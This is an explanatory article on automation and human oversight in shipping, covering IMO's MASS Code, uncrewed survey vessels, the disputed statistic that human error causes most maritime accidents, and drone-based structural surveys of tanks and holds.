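# Full automation and human oversight in maritime inspection and operations

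## What is being automated at sea, and what do people still do?

Maritime automation is the use of software and machines for work that seafarers and ship surveyors have traditionally done in person, such as keeping a lookout, steering, monitoring engines and climbing through tanks to look for cracks. It ranges from the autopilot on a fully crewed ship to a survey vessel that spends weeks at sea with nobody aboard. When software or a machine takes over one of these tasks, which errors go away, which new ones appear, and who notices them?

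A lookout camera does not get sleepy on a night watch, which removes one familiar reason for missing another ship. But fog or dried salt on the lens can block its view. On a crewed bridge, the officer can see the fog too, and can send someone to wipe the salt off the lens. On an uncrewed ship, meaning one with nobody aboard, either the software or a person ashore has to detect that the picture is useless.

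### The work of a crew

A large cargo ship typically carries about twenty people. On the bridge, an officer navigates, keeps a lookout by eye and ear as well as by radar, and decides when to give way under the 1972 international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, known as COLREG. Engineers look after the main engine, generators and pumps. On many modern ships they already leave the engine room unattended at night and rely on an alarm to wake the engineer on duty. The crew also repair machinery, handle the ropes when the ship moors, keep the cargo secure and in good condition, and fight fires themselves when the ship is far from land.

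Governments wrote most shipping rules assuming these people would be there. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, reviewed how its treaties would apply to ships with varying amounts of automation, and finished the safety part in 2021. According to IMO's *Autonomous shipping*, a background page on the review, the reviewers found potential gaps where rules rely on manual operation, on alarms sounding on the bridge, or on people to fight fires, secure cargo, maintain equipment and keep watch.

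People who live on a ship also notice things that nobody told them to watch for, like a smell of hot oil or a new vibration, and a list of duties leaves this out. Kongsberg Maritime's *Remote control*, a supplier's account of two uncrewed survey vessels named Reach Remote 1 and 2, reports that seagulls nested on the satellite antennas of Reach Remote 1 and occasionally disrupted its connection to shore. On a crewed ship, somebody on deck would probably have spotted the nest, and losing the connection would have mattered much less.

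### Who checks the ship

A ship's flag State, the country where it is registered, certifies that the ship meets the international rules. Flag States often leave the technical work to classification societies, which set technical standards for ships and survey them. A surveyor examines the ship and decides whether it passes, though drones, crawlers and image software now do some of the visual inspection.

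Reach Remote 1, a 24-metre vessel that inspects gas infrastructure between Norway and the United Kingdom, shows how these roles fit together when there is no crew. According to the UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *UK–Norway collaboration enables vital offshore energy operations* (2026), the Norwegian Maritime Authority certified the vessel as flag State, and the classification society DNV surveyed it and checked it against established standards. The British agency then accepted the Norwegian certificate for work in UK waters, which spared the operator a second round of checks.

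For larger ships, IMO (2026) announced in May that it had adopted an international safety code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships, the MASS Code, which has applied voluntarily since 1 July 2026. MASS stands for maritime autonomous surface ship, a ship that can, to varying degrees, operate independently of human interaction. The agency expects to adopt a mandatory version of the code by July 2030, which would enter into force in January 2032.

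IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* also requires surveyors to test the autonomous and remote functions, the connection to shore and the remote operations centre, where people away from the ship can operate some or all of its functions. The centre needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates. A major software update can require an extra survey, as a major hull repair does on any ship.

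### Automating a task, moving it ashore, removing the crew

The word "autonomous" often covers three different changes. A shipowner can automate a function, so that software decides what an officer used to decide. They can also move control of a function ashore, so that a person still decides but from a remote operations centre, or they can take the crew off. Automation and shore control are each possible with a full crew aboard, but taking the crew off requires at least one of them.

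The survey company Ocean Infinity runs some vessels with a smaller crew aboard and part of the control moved ashore. *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn’t Mean Operating Without People* (Haagensen, 2026), written by an Ocean Infinity executive, describes specialists on land who operate these ships' survey equipment, check data and watch for marine mammals. It also describes several vessels with nobody aboard working at once under a single onshore control centre. This is a company's account of its own service, and judging how well one centre can attend to several vessels would take separate evidence.

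Even regulators blur the distinction between autonomous and remotely operated vessels. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency calls Reach Remote 1 "fully autonomous". But its owner, Reach Subsea, wrote in *Reach Remote 1* (2025) that Norway's first permit for the vessel to work without a support vessel nearby was for operating "entirely through remote operations". The difference matters for safety because software and remote operators fail in different ways. A remote operator, a qualified person who runs some or all of a ship's functions from ashore, can misread a radar screen or get tired just as an officer aboard can, and also depends on a communications link.

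In the MASS Code, IMO uses "autonomous" only for equipment that can determine control actions without human intervention under specified conditions. A ship counts as a MASS only if its autonomous or remotely operated technology augments or replaces something the crew would otherwise do, so more automation is not enough by itself.

*A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, a critique from the National University of Singapore's Centre for International Law that cites the draft text, objected that "remote operation" might mean computers on ship and shore exchanging data with no person involved. The adopted definition covers any operation from outside the ship and does not mention a human. Elsewhere, however, the Code requires a remote operator to be a person and every ship to have a human master, aboard or ashore, who has overall responsibility for it. A person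 is therefore always responsible, but the word "remote" alone does not indicate whether a person is steering.

A collision on Lake Erie on 10 August 2024 shows what can go wrong when an owner removes the crew and automates only some of their work. *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* (Schuler, 2026) summarises the findings of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Software was holding the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's uncrewed research craft, less than five metres long, in position by returning it to preset waypoints whenever it drifted more than 150 feet (46 metres) away. A 45-foot recreational boat ran into the craft, which became entangled in one of the boat's propeller units. One person suffered a minor injury, and the craft, valued at about $186,000, was a total loss.

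Only about a foot of the hull showed above the water, and the craft had no horn or other sound signal. Its software kept it on station but could not assess nearby traffic or steer out of the way. A remote pilot was monitoring it from shore, but the investigators judged that monitoring passive and insufficient for the conditions, and concluded that the craft in effect had no proper lookout. The NTSB recommended that the agency match remote monitoring to what each vessel can do by itself, where it is working and which mode it is in.

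### From degrees of autonomy to single functions

For its treaty review, IMO sorted ships into four degrees of autonomy:

| Degree | Seafarers aboard | Who controls the ship |
|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | Seafarers aboard, with automated processes and decision support |
| Two | Yes, available to take control | People at another location |
| Three | No | People at another location |
| Four | Not stated | The ship's own operating system |

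Articles about autonomous shipping still use these degrees, often as if they were official classes of ship. West P&I's *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)*, a guide from a shipowners' liability insurer, points out that IMO meant them only to structure the review and that they have no mandatory status. The degrees also mix where the people are with who makes the decisions, and degree four is defined only by who makes the decisions. A single degree poorly describes a ship that leaves port under an officer's command and crosses an ocean under software control.

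The MASS Code instead treats each ship function separately. DNV's *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea* describes autonomy as arriving one function and one system at a time. The Code divides navigation into four parts: planning the voyage, maintaining situational awareness, avoiding collisions and groundings, and following the route. Situational awareness here means knowing what is around the ship and what state it is in, understanding what that means, and predicting what will happen next. Any of the four parts can be autonomous or remotely operated while the others stay with an officer on the bridge.

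Each combination is a mode of operation, and one voyage can use several. An officer might steer the ship out of harbour, then supervise while software handles collision avoidance in open water, with engineers ashore monitoring the machinery throughout. A table in the record that accompanies the ship's certificate lists who or what performs each function in every phase of the voyage, who or what supervises it, and where they are.

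This takes more paperwork than a label from one to four, but it would expose a gap like the one on Lake Erie, because somebody would have to fill in the box for lookout. It also draws attention to transfers of control. Shipping Australia (2026), an industry association, says people need to understand, among other things, who has authority during a port approach and how control passes between ship and shore.

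### What happens when fog blinds the camera

The Code has separate terms for the limits of a single system and those of the whole ship, and they are easy to confuse. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is supposed to work. For example, a cargo ship's collision-avoidance software might use radar, along with cameras that its designers have shown to work when visibility is at least two nautical miles. That visibility condition is part of the cameras' operational design domain. The ship's operational envelope describes what the whole ship can do and the limits within which it may operate, which cover weather, area, communications and traffic. IMO gives the example of a cap on the number of other ships within six nautical miles.

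Now suppose fog cuts visibility to half a mile, which puts the cameras outside their design domain. Suppose also that the approved envelope lets the ship continue on radar alone, at reduced speed, as long as traffic is light. The ship is then in a degraded state, meaning that one system has left its domain but the ship is still inside its envelope.

An hour later the ship comes upon a fishing fleet. There is too much traffic for radar alone, so the ship can no longer stay within its envelope and must enter a fallback state, which its designers defined in advance. It might stop, hold its position and alert the crew or the remote operators. If it cannot manage that either, perhaps because the engine has failed and it is drifting, the people in charge turn to a contingency plan. (The Code is not quite consistent here. A passage on redundancy uses "fallback state" for a system that carries on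 at reduced performance, which sounds more like a degraded state.)

The right fallback depends on where the ship is. Stopping is usually harmless in mid-ocean but obstructs other traffic in a narrow channel. The Code therefore allows for several fallback states, which can differ between phases of a voyage.

All of this depends on the first step, detecting whether the system is still within its design domain. Under the Code, an autonomous system should be able to do this itself. But if fog turns the camera image grey and the software classifies it as empty sea, the ship does not slow down and no alarm sounds. Only another sensor or a person can then catch the error.

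### What operates today

Automation is much further along on small vessels than on large ones. Reiner (2026), in *Autonomy Offshore*, reports that uncrewed surface and underwater craft already survey seabeds, inspect pipelines and cables and monitor offshore wind farms commercially, while uncrewed ocean crossings by large cargo ships remain a longer-term prospect. The consultancy Intelatus counted 825 designs and prototypes from more than 300 suppliers, though that figure gives little indication of how many vessels are at work. Survey work suits these craft because much of it involves following a planned route and collecting comparable data each time.

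Reach Remote 1 has gone further than most. It has surveyed a gas reservoir for Shell and worked for Equinor and TotalEnergies, mostly on surveys and inspections without physical contact. In February 2026, Reach Subsea (2026) announced full flag-State approval for commercial work in European waters and a contract to inspect a large part of Norwegian gas operator Gassco's undersea pipelines. The company still plans to use a conventionally crewed vessel for some of the Gassco work. Its sister ship, Reach Remote 2, began working off Australia in December 2025 and later completed a 26-day remote operation. Offshore Energy's *Reach Subsea cleared to operate in Australian waters* reports that the Australian survey certificate covers both the vessel and its remote operations centre. Most of this record comes from the owner and its supplier, so it is good evidence that the vessels do paid work but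 weaker evidence of how often something goes wrong.

More uncrewed vessels are joining national registers. In September 2026 the American company Saildrone announced that it had registered four of its Voyager vessels under the Danish flag (The Maritime Executive, *Saildrone USVs Receive Danish Flag Registration for European Operations*). On 2 December the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), a classification society, published requirements specifically for uncrewed surface vessels (Schuler, 2026, *ABS Rolls Out Classification Requirements for Unmanned Surface Vessels*).

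These fill a gap, because the MASS Code is for bigger ships. The U.S. Coast Guard (2026) says the Code covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more. Gross tonnage measures internal volume, and a 24-metre vessel would normally be well below 500. IMO only invites governments to apply the Code to smaller vessels as far as practicable, so national rules mostly govern the craft now working without crews. Authorities do not always know where those craft are. MarineLink's *Coast Guard Issues Notice on Unmanned Vessels* (2026) reports that the Coast Guard found several uncrewed operations in and near the approaches to major West Coast ports that nobody had coordinated beforehand with the Captains of the Port, the Coast Guard officers in charge of safety and security in each port area.

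Most large cargo ships still have crews. The exceptions are a limited number of vessels and trials, including Japan's. Shipbuilders are adding software that assists officers. The Korean company Avikus makes one such system, which its parent group HD Hyundai installs as standard on new ships.

In June 2026 Avikus, ABS, the shipbuilder HD Hyundai Heavy Industries and the shipowner Polaris Shipping agreed to study a further step, a "conditional unmanned bridge". Under the plan, described in MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026), officers would leave the bridge of a very large ore carrier unstaffed only under defined low-risk conditions, such as an open-ocean passage. Avikus will specify the navigation system, the shipbuilder will work out design changes, and ABS will review safety and check for conflicts with existing rules.

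The hard part is deciding when the bridge may be empty. The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* reports that Polaris will use operating data from the 325,000-tonne ship to decide this, taking into account how long its crew need to respond. If two ships approach head-on at 14 knots each, and the software first reports the other ship at six nautical miles, they will meet in about thirteen minutes. In that time an officer has to wake up, reach the bridge, understand the situation and turn a very heavy ship.

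Avikus, which sells the technology, expects the unmanned bridge to be the first form of autonomous shipping on the market under the MASS Code. The partners have so far agreed to a concept study, from which they plan to produce a technical publication, but they have not announced a voyage with an empty bridge.

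## How many accidents come from human error, and would removing the crew prevent them?

Arguments for taking people off ships often cite the statistic that human error causes 80 percent of maritime accidents, or somewhere between 75 and 96 percent. Removing the crew might prevent most accidents if the people aboard made all those mistakes and nobody else made new ones in their place, but the figure includes mistakes by people who never set foot on the ship. It is also decades old and leaves out the accidents that crews prevent.

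### Where the figure comes from

In *Searching for the origins of the myth* (2021), Krzysztof Wróbel looked for the source of the claim that human error causes 80 percent of maritime accidents. He found that writers on the subject confuse "human element", "human factor" and "human error". A badly placed alarm panel, for example, is a human factor because it affects how well people work, but the officer who misses the alarm gets blamed for an error.

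In the preface to a June 1976 report, the US Maritime Transportation Research Board wrote that at least 80 percent of casualties were related to human error. (In shipping, a casualty is an accident to a ship as well as an injury to a person.) *Human Error Analysis in USA Marine Accidents Reports* (Sánchez-Beaskoetxea, 2017) lists eight published statements of this kind, five of which give 80 percent or slightly more. It cites a 1997 conference paper to credit the original figure to a British research board in 1976, but the board was probably the American one.

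The wider range, 75 to 96 percent, comes from a paper that A. M. Rothblum presented to a US safety congress in 2000. In *The Impact of Autonomous Ships on Safety at Sea*, De Vos, Hekkenberg and Valdez Banda (2021) checked the references behind such claims and found that few authors had done their own counting. Two recent papers relied on Rothblum, who had relied on studies from the early 1990s.

The range combines separate results for different kinds of accident and is not a margin of error around one measurement. *Human Error in Shipping* lists figures of 84 to 88 percent for tanker accidents, 79 percent for groundings of towing vessels, and 89 to 96 percent for collisions. A Dutch study of 100 casualties found that human error contributed to 96 of them.

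Newer official counts are lower but still attribute most accidents to human error. The European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA), which collects accident data from national investigators, attributed 62 percent of 880 accidents investigated between 2011 and 2015 to erroneous human action. Its 2019 overview gave 65 percent. Shipping has no agreed figure, and estimates differ partly because of what investigators decide to count.

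### Whose error, and how much of the cause?

The 1976 board defined human error as acts or omissions by maritime personnel that cause or contribute to an accident or a near-accident. This definition is broad because it includes errors that only contribute. The board's list of fourteen causes, which Sánchez-Beaskoetxea reproduces, includes inattention, fatigue and alcohol, but also inefficient bridge design, inadequate lights and markers, and inadequate rules of the road. The officer on watch is not responsible for the last three. Rothblum likewise wrote of accidents caused "at least in part" by human error. Another work in Sánchez-Beaskoetxea's collection goes further and suggests that every accident at sea results from human error, because people always have some input into a ship's design or operation.

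A single accident can be recorded under several headings. Zalewski and Posacka (2021), in *Analysis of ship accidents based on European statistical surveys*, reproduce an example from EMSA's reporting model in which a ship's main engine stops during maintenance, the crew cannot drop the anchors, and the ship runs aground. Investigators can record both an equipment failure and human errors. Beneath those they can record missing tools, inadequate checklists, ignored training and poor maintenance policy, some of it aboard and some in the company's office ashore. The same case can therefore be used to argue that people cause accidents or that machinery does.

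The same overlap explains why another common statistic seems to contradict the 80 percent. MarineLink's *By the Numbers* (2026), which summarises a review by the insurer Allianz, reports 2,818 shipping incidents worldwide in 2025, of which 1,505, or 53 percent, involved machinery damage or failure. Both percentages could be right, because an engine failure may itself result from human error, such as a skipped overhaul.

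Investigators often don't classify the causes of an accident. EMSA's annual reports list about 19,600 casualties and incidents for 2014 to 2019, according to Zalewski and Posacka. For roughly nine in ten of these, investigators had either not analysed the contributing factors or not assigned them to any group. Zalewski and Posacka suspect that some national investigators avoid naming a cause because it could look like assigning guilt. Any percentage for human error drawn from the remaining tenth depends heavily on which accidents were fully investigated.

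In *Human error in marine accidents*, Sánchez Beaskoetxea Gómez, Basterrechea Iribar and colleagues (2021) at the University of the Basque Country tried to separate crew errors from other people's errors. They reviewed the accident reports that the NTSB, the US agency that investigated the Lake Erie collision, published between June 1975 and September 2017. Human error played a part in 75 percent of the accidents and crew error in 46 percent, according to the university's *Distinguishing human error in marine accidents* (2021). Shore staff, port staff, inspectors, company managers and pilots made the other errors. Pilots are local navigators who come aboard to guide ships through ports and narrow channels, and are not part of the crew.

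Crew error played a part in 46 percent of all accidents, or about 61 percent of those involving human error. These figures do not support the university's summary, which concluded that the crew was to blame for less than half of human error. On cargo and passenger ships, human error played a part in 82 percent of accidents and crew error in 43 percent, so the crew's share was roughly half. On fishing vessels, nearly all the human error was the crew's. The study still weakens the case for removing crews from cargo ships, because about half of the human error there came from people whose jobs would continue in some form. An uncrewed ship entering a difficult port would still need a pilot's local knowledge, and a pilot guiding it from shore might make the same mistakes.

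The result also depends on whether ships or reports are counted. In the 2017 version of this work, Sánchez-Beaskoetxea examined 161 reports involving 192 ships and found crew error on 50.5 percent of the ships but in 53.4 percent of the reports. Adding the 28.1 percent of ships with errors by other people gave 78.6 percent, which is close to 80 percent but is valid only if no ship appears in both groups. Among tugs with crew error, the rate of navigation errors was 140.9 percent, because one accident can involve several such errors.

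### The failures that crews catch

Accident databases are better at showing how many accidents happened than why they happened. World Ports' *EMSA*, a summary of the agency's 2025 overview, gives 26,751 marine casualties and incidents reported by EU member states from 2015 to 2024, an average of 2,675 a year. The 2024 total was 2,659, which was 50 fewer than in 2023 and 24 more than in 2022. Ships lost, deaths and injuries in 2024 were also mostly near or below their ten-year averages. EMSA published its *Annual Overview of Marine Casualties and Incidents 2026* (2026) on 13 October, with an interactive dashboard.

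These totals can show how safe ships are only when divided by a measure of activity, such as the number of voyages or hours at sea. Judging the crew also requires comparing accidents with the number of times something dangerous happened and someone aboard dealt with it. Accident reports cannot show the part that crews played in incidents that never became accidents, as the shipping magazine Hansa (2021) points out.

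Accident records make crews look worse than they are. De Vos and colleagues explain that when a system fails and the crew fix it, usually nobody files a report, but if the crew do not fix it, investigators may record a human error because somebody responded inadequately.

International safety management rules require companies to collect reports of near misses, which are events that would have caused a loss if not for luck. Yet Zalewski and Posacka found more than 16,000 accidents in EMSA's figures for 2014 to 2020 and only about 3,000 lesser incidents. One would expect near misses to outnumber accidents, so they infer that many go unreported.

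Fear is one reason. In *Effective Learning from Safety Events Reporting Takes Two*, Carrera Arce and Baumler report from early interviews with seafarers and investigators that ships' crews and shore managers distrust each other, and that seafarers fear punishment for speaking up. They also describe SHIELD, a database that the EU-funded SAFEMODE project designed for shipping and aviation. It has a category for actions by people or technical systems that stopped an event from getting worse or limited the harm. Well-kept records of such actions would supply some of the missing denominator.

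Suppose, using invented numbers, that the ships in a fleet meet 1,000 dangerous faults a year, such as a steering failure or a wrong position on the chart. The crews catch 990 of them, and the other ten become accidents. The crews also cause 40 accidents through their own mistakes. Investigators see only the 50 accidents and attribute 80 percent of them to crew error.

Removing the crews would eliminate their 40 accidents, but software and people ashore would then have to catch the 1,000 faults. The fleet would have 10 accidents a year instead of 50 if they caught 99 percent of the faults, 50 if they caught 95 percent, and 100 if they caught 90 percent. Accidents caused by the new system's own errors would add to these totals. The 80 percent figure therefore doesn't show whether removing crews would greatly reduce the number of accidents, leave it unchanged, or double it.

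### A hundred accidents, replayed without a crew

There are not yet enough large uncrewed cargo ships to compare directly with crewed ones. Wróbel, Montewka and Kujala (2017), in *Towards the assessment of potential impact of unmanned vessels on maritime transportation*, instead examined 100 accident reports from official investigators, involving 119 vessels. For each accident, they asked whether it would have been more or less likely if the ship had been unmanned, and whether it would have ended better or worse if it had happened anyway.

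They imagined a ship that sails itself across the ocean and calls a remote operator when it detects trouble, at the point where an officer on a crewed ship would have called the master. They also assumed that its control system would handle most normal conditions and detect unexpected ones in ample time. They call this assumption somewhat idealistic, and it makes the unmanned ship look safer, particularly in collisions, which late detection alone often causes.

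To answer the first question, they sorted the causes of each accident into 21 categories, from gaps in legislation to an individual's unsafe act. They had already judged how each category would affect an unmanned ship. Hardware faults would be a bigger problem, since nobody could maintain or adjust the equipment by hand. Bad planning would matter less, since software and people ashore could check the plan several times. When the causes of an accident suggested different answers, they went by the most direct cause.

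| Type of accident | Reports | Less likely if unmanned | More likely | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 33 | 24 | 2 | 7 |
| Collision | 19 | 16 | 2 | 1 |
| Fire or explosion | 24 | 6 | 7 | 11 |
| Flooding | 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Loss of stability, structure or buoyancy | 11 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| Damage to cargo | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| All | 100 | 47 | 16 | 37 |

Nearly all of the benefit is in groundings and collisions. For everything else, "more likely" outnumbers "less likely" by twelve to seven.

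The overall share of accidents that become less likely, 47 percent, therefore depends on the mix of accidents. Groundings and collisions made up 52 of the 100 reports, but 73 percent of accidents in the worldwide statistics cited in the paper. Reweighting the results to match those statistics would raise the share to about 60 percent. De Vos and colleagues, using a different database, found that navigation accidents were only 44 percent of serious ones, and reweighting to that figure would lower the share to about 42 percent. Neither estimate predicts how many accidents would disappear, because "less likely" could mean anything from slightly less likely to almost impossible.

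Judging by the paper's descriptions of all six accident types, having no crew aboard would have made the outcome worse in about half of the 100 cases and better in about an eighth. Sixteen of the 24 fires and six of the nine floodings would have done more damage.

The fire on the container ship *Charlotte Maersk* in July 2010 shows that removing the crew can affect the likelihood of an accident and its consequences differently. A chemical in one container exploded after overheating in the sun. The shipper had followed the rules of the time, which did not require refrigeration, so having no crew would not have changed the likelihood of the fire. But the crew spent a day bringing it under control with outside help, and had to open some containers to put out the fires inside, which Wróbel and colleagues judged nearly impossible to do remotely.

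The authors acknowledge that their method leaned towards finding worse outcomes. They could judge an accident less serious without a crew only if people had died or been badly hurt, or if having people aboard had been a hindrance, for example when the release of carbon dioxide into a burning space was delayed because someone was missing. Many more circumstances could lead them to judge it more serious. They rated only about 30 percent of their results as having low uncertainty. Because they started from accidents that had happened, they could not count the ones that crews had prevented, so the likelihood results are probably too favourable to unmanned ships.

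### Lives spared and accidents avoided

An uncrewed ship can reduce deaths even if it has as many accidents as a crewed one, because there is no crew aboard to be killed. De Vos and colleagues separated this effect from the effect of better navigation, which many forecasts of safer shipping do not do.

The study covers 14,887 serious accidents between 2000 and 2018, drawn from a commercial database and involving cargo, fishing and service vessels built since 1980. It excludes passenger ships, which exist to carry people. In these accidents, 3,306 people died and 1,724 ships were lost. The study models six scenarios. In three, the ships have no crew but just as many accidents as before. In the other three, the crew stay aboard and software prevents a share of navigation accidents, ranging from none to all. Navigation accidents are collisions, groundings and impacts with fixed or floating objects.

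| Ships that change | Lives saved a year: no crew, same accidents | Lives saved a year: crew aboard, fewer navigation accidents | Ships saved a year: crew aboard, fewer navigation accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo ships under 120 metres | 83 (47%) | 0–22 (up to 13%) | 0–13 (up to 14%) |
| All cargo ships | 121 (70%) | 0–27 (up to 16%) | 0–19 (up to 21%) |
| All ships in the study | 174 (100%) | 0–36 (up to 21%) | 0–27 (up to 30%) |

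Perfect navigation on every cargo ship would save at most 27 lives a year, compared with 121 if the ships had no crew. Navigation accidents made up 44 percent of accidents but only 21 percent of deaths, because ships that run aground often stay upright long enough for people to get off. More people die when a ship takes on water and sinks, or catches fire.

The 100 percent in the bottom row is true by definition, since it assumes that nobody is aboard these vessels at sea. The figure for small cargo ships is more useful, because they made up 23 percent of the fleet studied but accounted for nearly half of the deaths. Crew wages also tend to take up the largest share of the budget on these ships, so owners have a commercial reason to start with them.

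De Vos and colleagues counted only people who died when something happened to the ship, but removing the crew would also prevent deaths in everyday work at sea. EMSA's figures for 2011 to 2018 include 388 deaths of the first kind and 308 of the second, from accidents like slipping or falling overboard. Some of the second kind would still occur if workers had to board for mooring and repairs. Most of the people who die are crew. The Brussels Times' *EU-registered ships saw 22 fatalities in 2025, deaths rise globally* (2026) reports, from Eurostat data, that 19 of the 22 people killed in 2025 in accidents involving EU-registered ships were crew members.

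Two assumptions could make the estimates too generous. One is that uncrewed ships would have no more fires, floodings or breakdowns than crewed ones. This rests on the argument that regulators would not accept less safe ships, not on evidence from operations. But of the 33 fires and floodings that Wróbel and colleagues studied, ten would have been more likely without a crew, seven less likely and 16 just as likely. Twenty-two of the 33 would have done more damage, so a fleet without crews could lose more ships even if fewer people died.

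The other assumption concerns people on other vessels. If an uncrewed cargo ship hits a fishing boat, the fishing crew are in as much danger as before, and perhaps more. Wróbel and colleagues note that after some collisions, one crew had to abandon ship and the other ship picked them up. An uncrewed ship might be unable to do that.

### Tired officers, and where their errors go

The case for automation is strongest for groundings and collisions. In 24 of the 33 groundings that Wróbel and colleagues studied, the officers were distracted, were following a bad passage plan, or made some other mistake that a computer could in theory prevent. Many of the groundings involved small coastal ships with crews of seven or eight, which leaves few people to share the night watches. A poor lookout was the main cause of many of the collisions.

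Ships already have safeguards against an officer falling asleep. A second person should be on lookout, and an alarm sounds if nobody on the bridge resets it at set intervals. In most of the fatigue-related cases that Wróbel and colleagues examined, neither safeguard worked. A system that compares the ship's position with its planned track can raise the alarm or turn the ship while there is still room, which telling tired crews to be more careful will not achieve.

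This is a strong reason to automate parts of the watch, but a weaker one to remove the crew. The same software could monitor the ship's track while an officer stayed aboard to deal with a fire or a flooded compartment. The drawback is that people are poor at supervising a machine that nearly always works.

With the crew gone, other people's mistakes matter more. Wróbel and colleagues argue that human error would move to a control centre hundreds of miles away, where an operator might misread the sensor data or not realise how the weather was affecting the ship. They point to aerial drones and autonomous underwater vehicles, where human error remains a common cause of accidents although nobody is aboard. Designers can also fail to plan for a situation the ship later meets, and a maintenance team can miss a worn part that an engineer at sea would have heard. A design mistake may affect more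 than one ship, because every vessel running the same software has it, whereas a tired officer endangers one ship and whatever is nearby.

Removing a person also removes a check on other people's work. *Common misunderstandings about the human element*, from IMarEST, a professional body for marine engineers and scientists, makes this point in response to the belief that automated systems are necessarily safer. For example, an officer who looks out of the window can catch a mistake that someone else made in the chart.

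Past accident reports are a poor guide to how often these more distant errors would cause harm on an uncrewed ship. Carrera Arce and Baumler say that investigators mostly record the mistakes of people at the scene and seldom trace them back to management or design. When the NTSB did look further, in its 2019 investigations, it concluded that insufficient oversight by organisations caused about one in three accidents.

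A falling share of crew error does not prove that technology is making ships safer. Sánchez-Beaskoetxea found that the share of ships with crew error dropped from 56.6 percent in accidents up to 2010 to 46.5 percent afterwards, and suggested that better navigation systems might be one reason. But the earlier group covers 76 ships over about 35 years, and the later one covers 116 over about five. The NTSB was evidently publishing many more reports in the later period, so the two groups may contain different kinds of accident.

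The share of accidents attributed to human error could rise even as ships became safer. If automation prevented nine accidents out of ten, investigators might trace every remaining one to a programmer, a maintenance manager or a remote operator, and the share would then be 100 percent. To find out whether removing the crew had helped, they would need to compare accidents per voyage or per hour at sea. Large uncrewed ships do not yet have nearly enough operating experience for that comparison.

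## How are ships and offshore structures inspected without sending people in?

Inspection is a narrower job than running a ship, and machines already do part of it. A drone can film the top of a cargo hold without anyone climbing up there. A surveyor still has to decide whether the steel is sound, and rules that the IMO adopted in May 2026 require the surveyor to be present while the drone flies.

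The new rules amend the ESP Code, IMO's mandatory inspection code for bulk carriers and oil tankers. These ships have a full renewal survey about every five years, with lighter surveys in between. The Code requires a close-up survey of many parts of the structure, in which the surveyor examines the steel from close range, normally within arm's reach.

### A close-up survey by hand

An inspection starts with a form, reproduced in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), on which the owner marks how the surveyor will reach each part of every hold and tank, such as the side frames, the bulkheads and the underside of the deck. The surveyor, the master, the owner's representative and the firm that will measure the steel then meet to check that everything is in place.

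The crew or a shipyard gang empty, ventilate and clean the space. They have to remove water, dirt, oil residue and loose rust scale, because a flake of scale can hide a crack. Somebody tests the air before anyone else goes in.

Getting to the steel is often the slow part of an inspection. Ships have built-in ladders and walkways, but these don't lead everywhere, and the hold of a large bulk carrier can be more than 20 metres deep. ABS (2022) lists the usual ways of reaching the rest, including scaffolding, ladders, ropes and rafts. For rafting, the crew partly fill a tank with water and the surveyor goes round it in an inflatable boat, inspecting the steel just above the waterline. The crew then change the water level and the surveyor goes round again.

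The surveyor looks up close for cracks, dents, buckled plates, corrosion and failing paint. They can scrape at a rust stain, tap a plate with a hammer, or hold a torch almost flat against the steel so that a shallow dent casts a shadow. Technicians measure plate thickness with an ultrasonic probe during the same visit.

If the rules allow a 16-millimetre plate to lose 20 percent of its thickness, or 3.2 millimetres, a plate that measures 13.4 millimetres passes. But it has lost 2.6 millimetres, about four-fifths of its allowance, and surveyors commonly call corrosion "substantial" once it passes three-quarters. They will want more readings nearby and will measure the same spot again at later surveys. The owner has to replace the plate if it is thinner than 12.8 millimetres.

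At the end, the surveyor decides whether to accept the structure, demand repairs before the ship sails, or let it sail with a deadline for the repairs.

### What makes tanks dangerous

Rusting steel uses up the oxygen in a closed tank, and oil cargo residue can give off poisonous or explosive gas. Someone short of oxygen may collapse without feeling ill first, and a colleague who rushes in to help without breathing apparatus can collapse too. Surveyors also work high up, on wet steel and in poor light.

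EMSA's count of deaths in everyday work at sea covers more than deaths in enclosed spaces, so it can't show how many people die in them. Estimating how many lives drones might save would also require knowing how many of those deaths happen during surveys, because crew and dockworkers also enter holds and tanks to clean, make repairs and handle cargo.

IMO has revised its recommendations on entering enclosed spaces, and governments are still discussing them. According to Bureau Veritas' *III 12 Summary Report* (2026), delegates at a sub-committee meeting that year also discussed systematic monitoring of carbon dioxide and called for a risk-based approach.

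Drones do more to reduce climbing than to keep people out of the tank. The 2026 rules require the same cleaning for a drone survey as for any other, so people still go in to clean. The pilot and surveyor may also work from the bottom of the tank. They avoid the risk of falling from scaffolding, but they still need safe air to breathe.

### The same survey with a drone

Remote inspection techniques use a camera carried by another person or a machine, so the surveyor doesn't have to climb. IMO approved guidelines for these techniques in May 2026. The International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) coordinated the group that wrote the draft guidelines. Its *Amendments to the 2011 ESP Code* (2025) contains a detailed draft from October 2025, which IMO may have changed in places before approving it.

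The inspection firm writes a plan that names the structures it wants to film, the equipment and the likely trouble spots. The firm also assesses risks such as a flat battery, a lost signal or a drone falling on someone. The flag State, or the classification society acting for it, reviews the plan and decides whether to accept it. An official statement of capability lists where the device can't go. The draft's examples include a drone that can't fit through a manhole smaller than 800 by 600 millimetres.

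Aerial drones suit dry holds and tanks, where they can reach the underside of the deck quickly. The draft calls for cages or similar protection around their propellers. Crawlers with magnetic wheels grip the plate and give a steadier base for measuring, but stiffeners get in their way. Underwater vehicles inspect flooded spaces and the outside of floating hulls. The draft also counts a camera on a long pole, or held by a rope climber, as a remote technique, since the surveyor stays out of reach of the steel. However, the adopted Code requires every approved firm to have a remotely operated platform.

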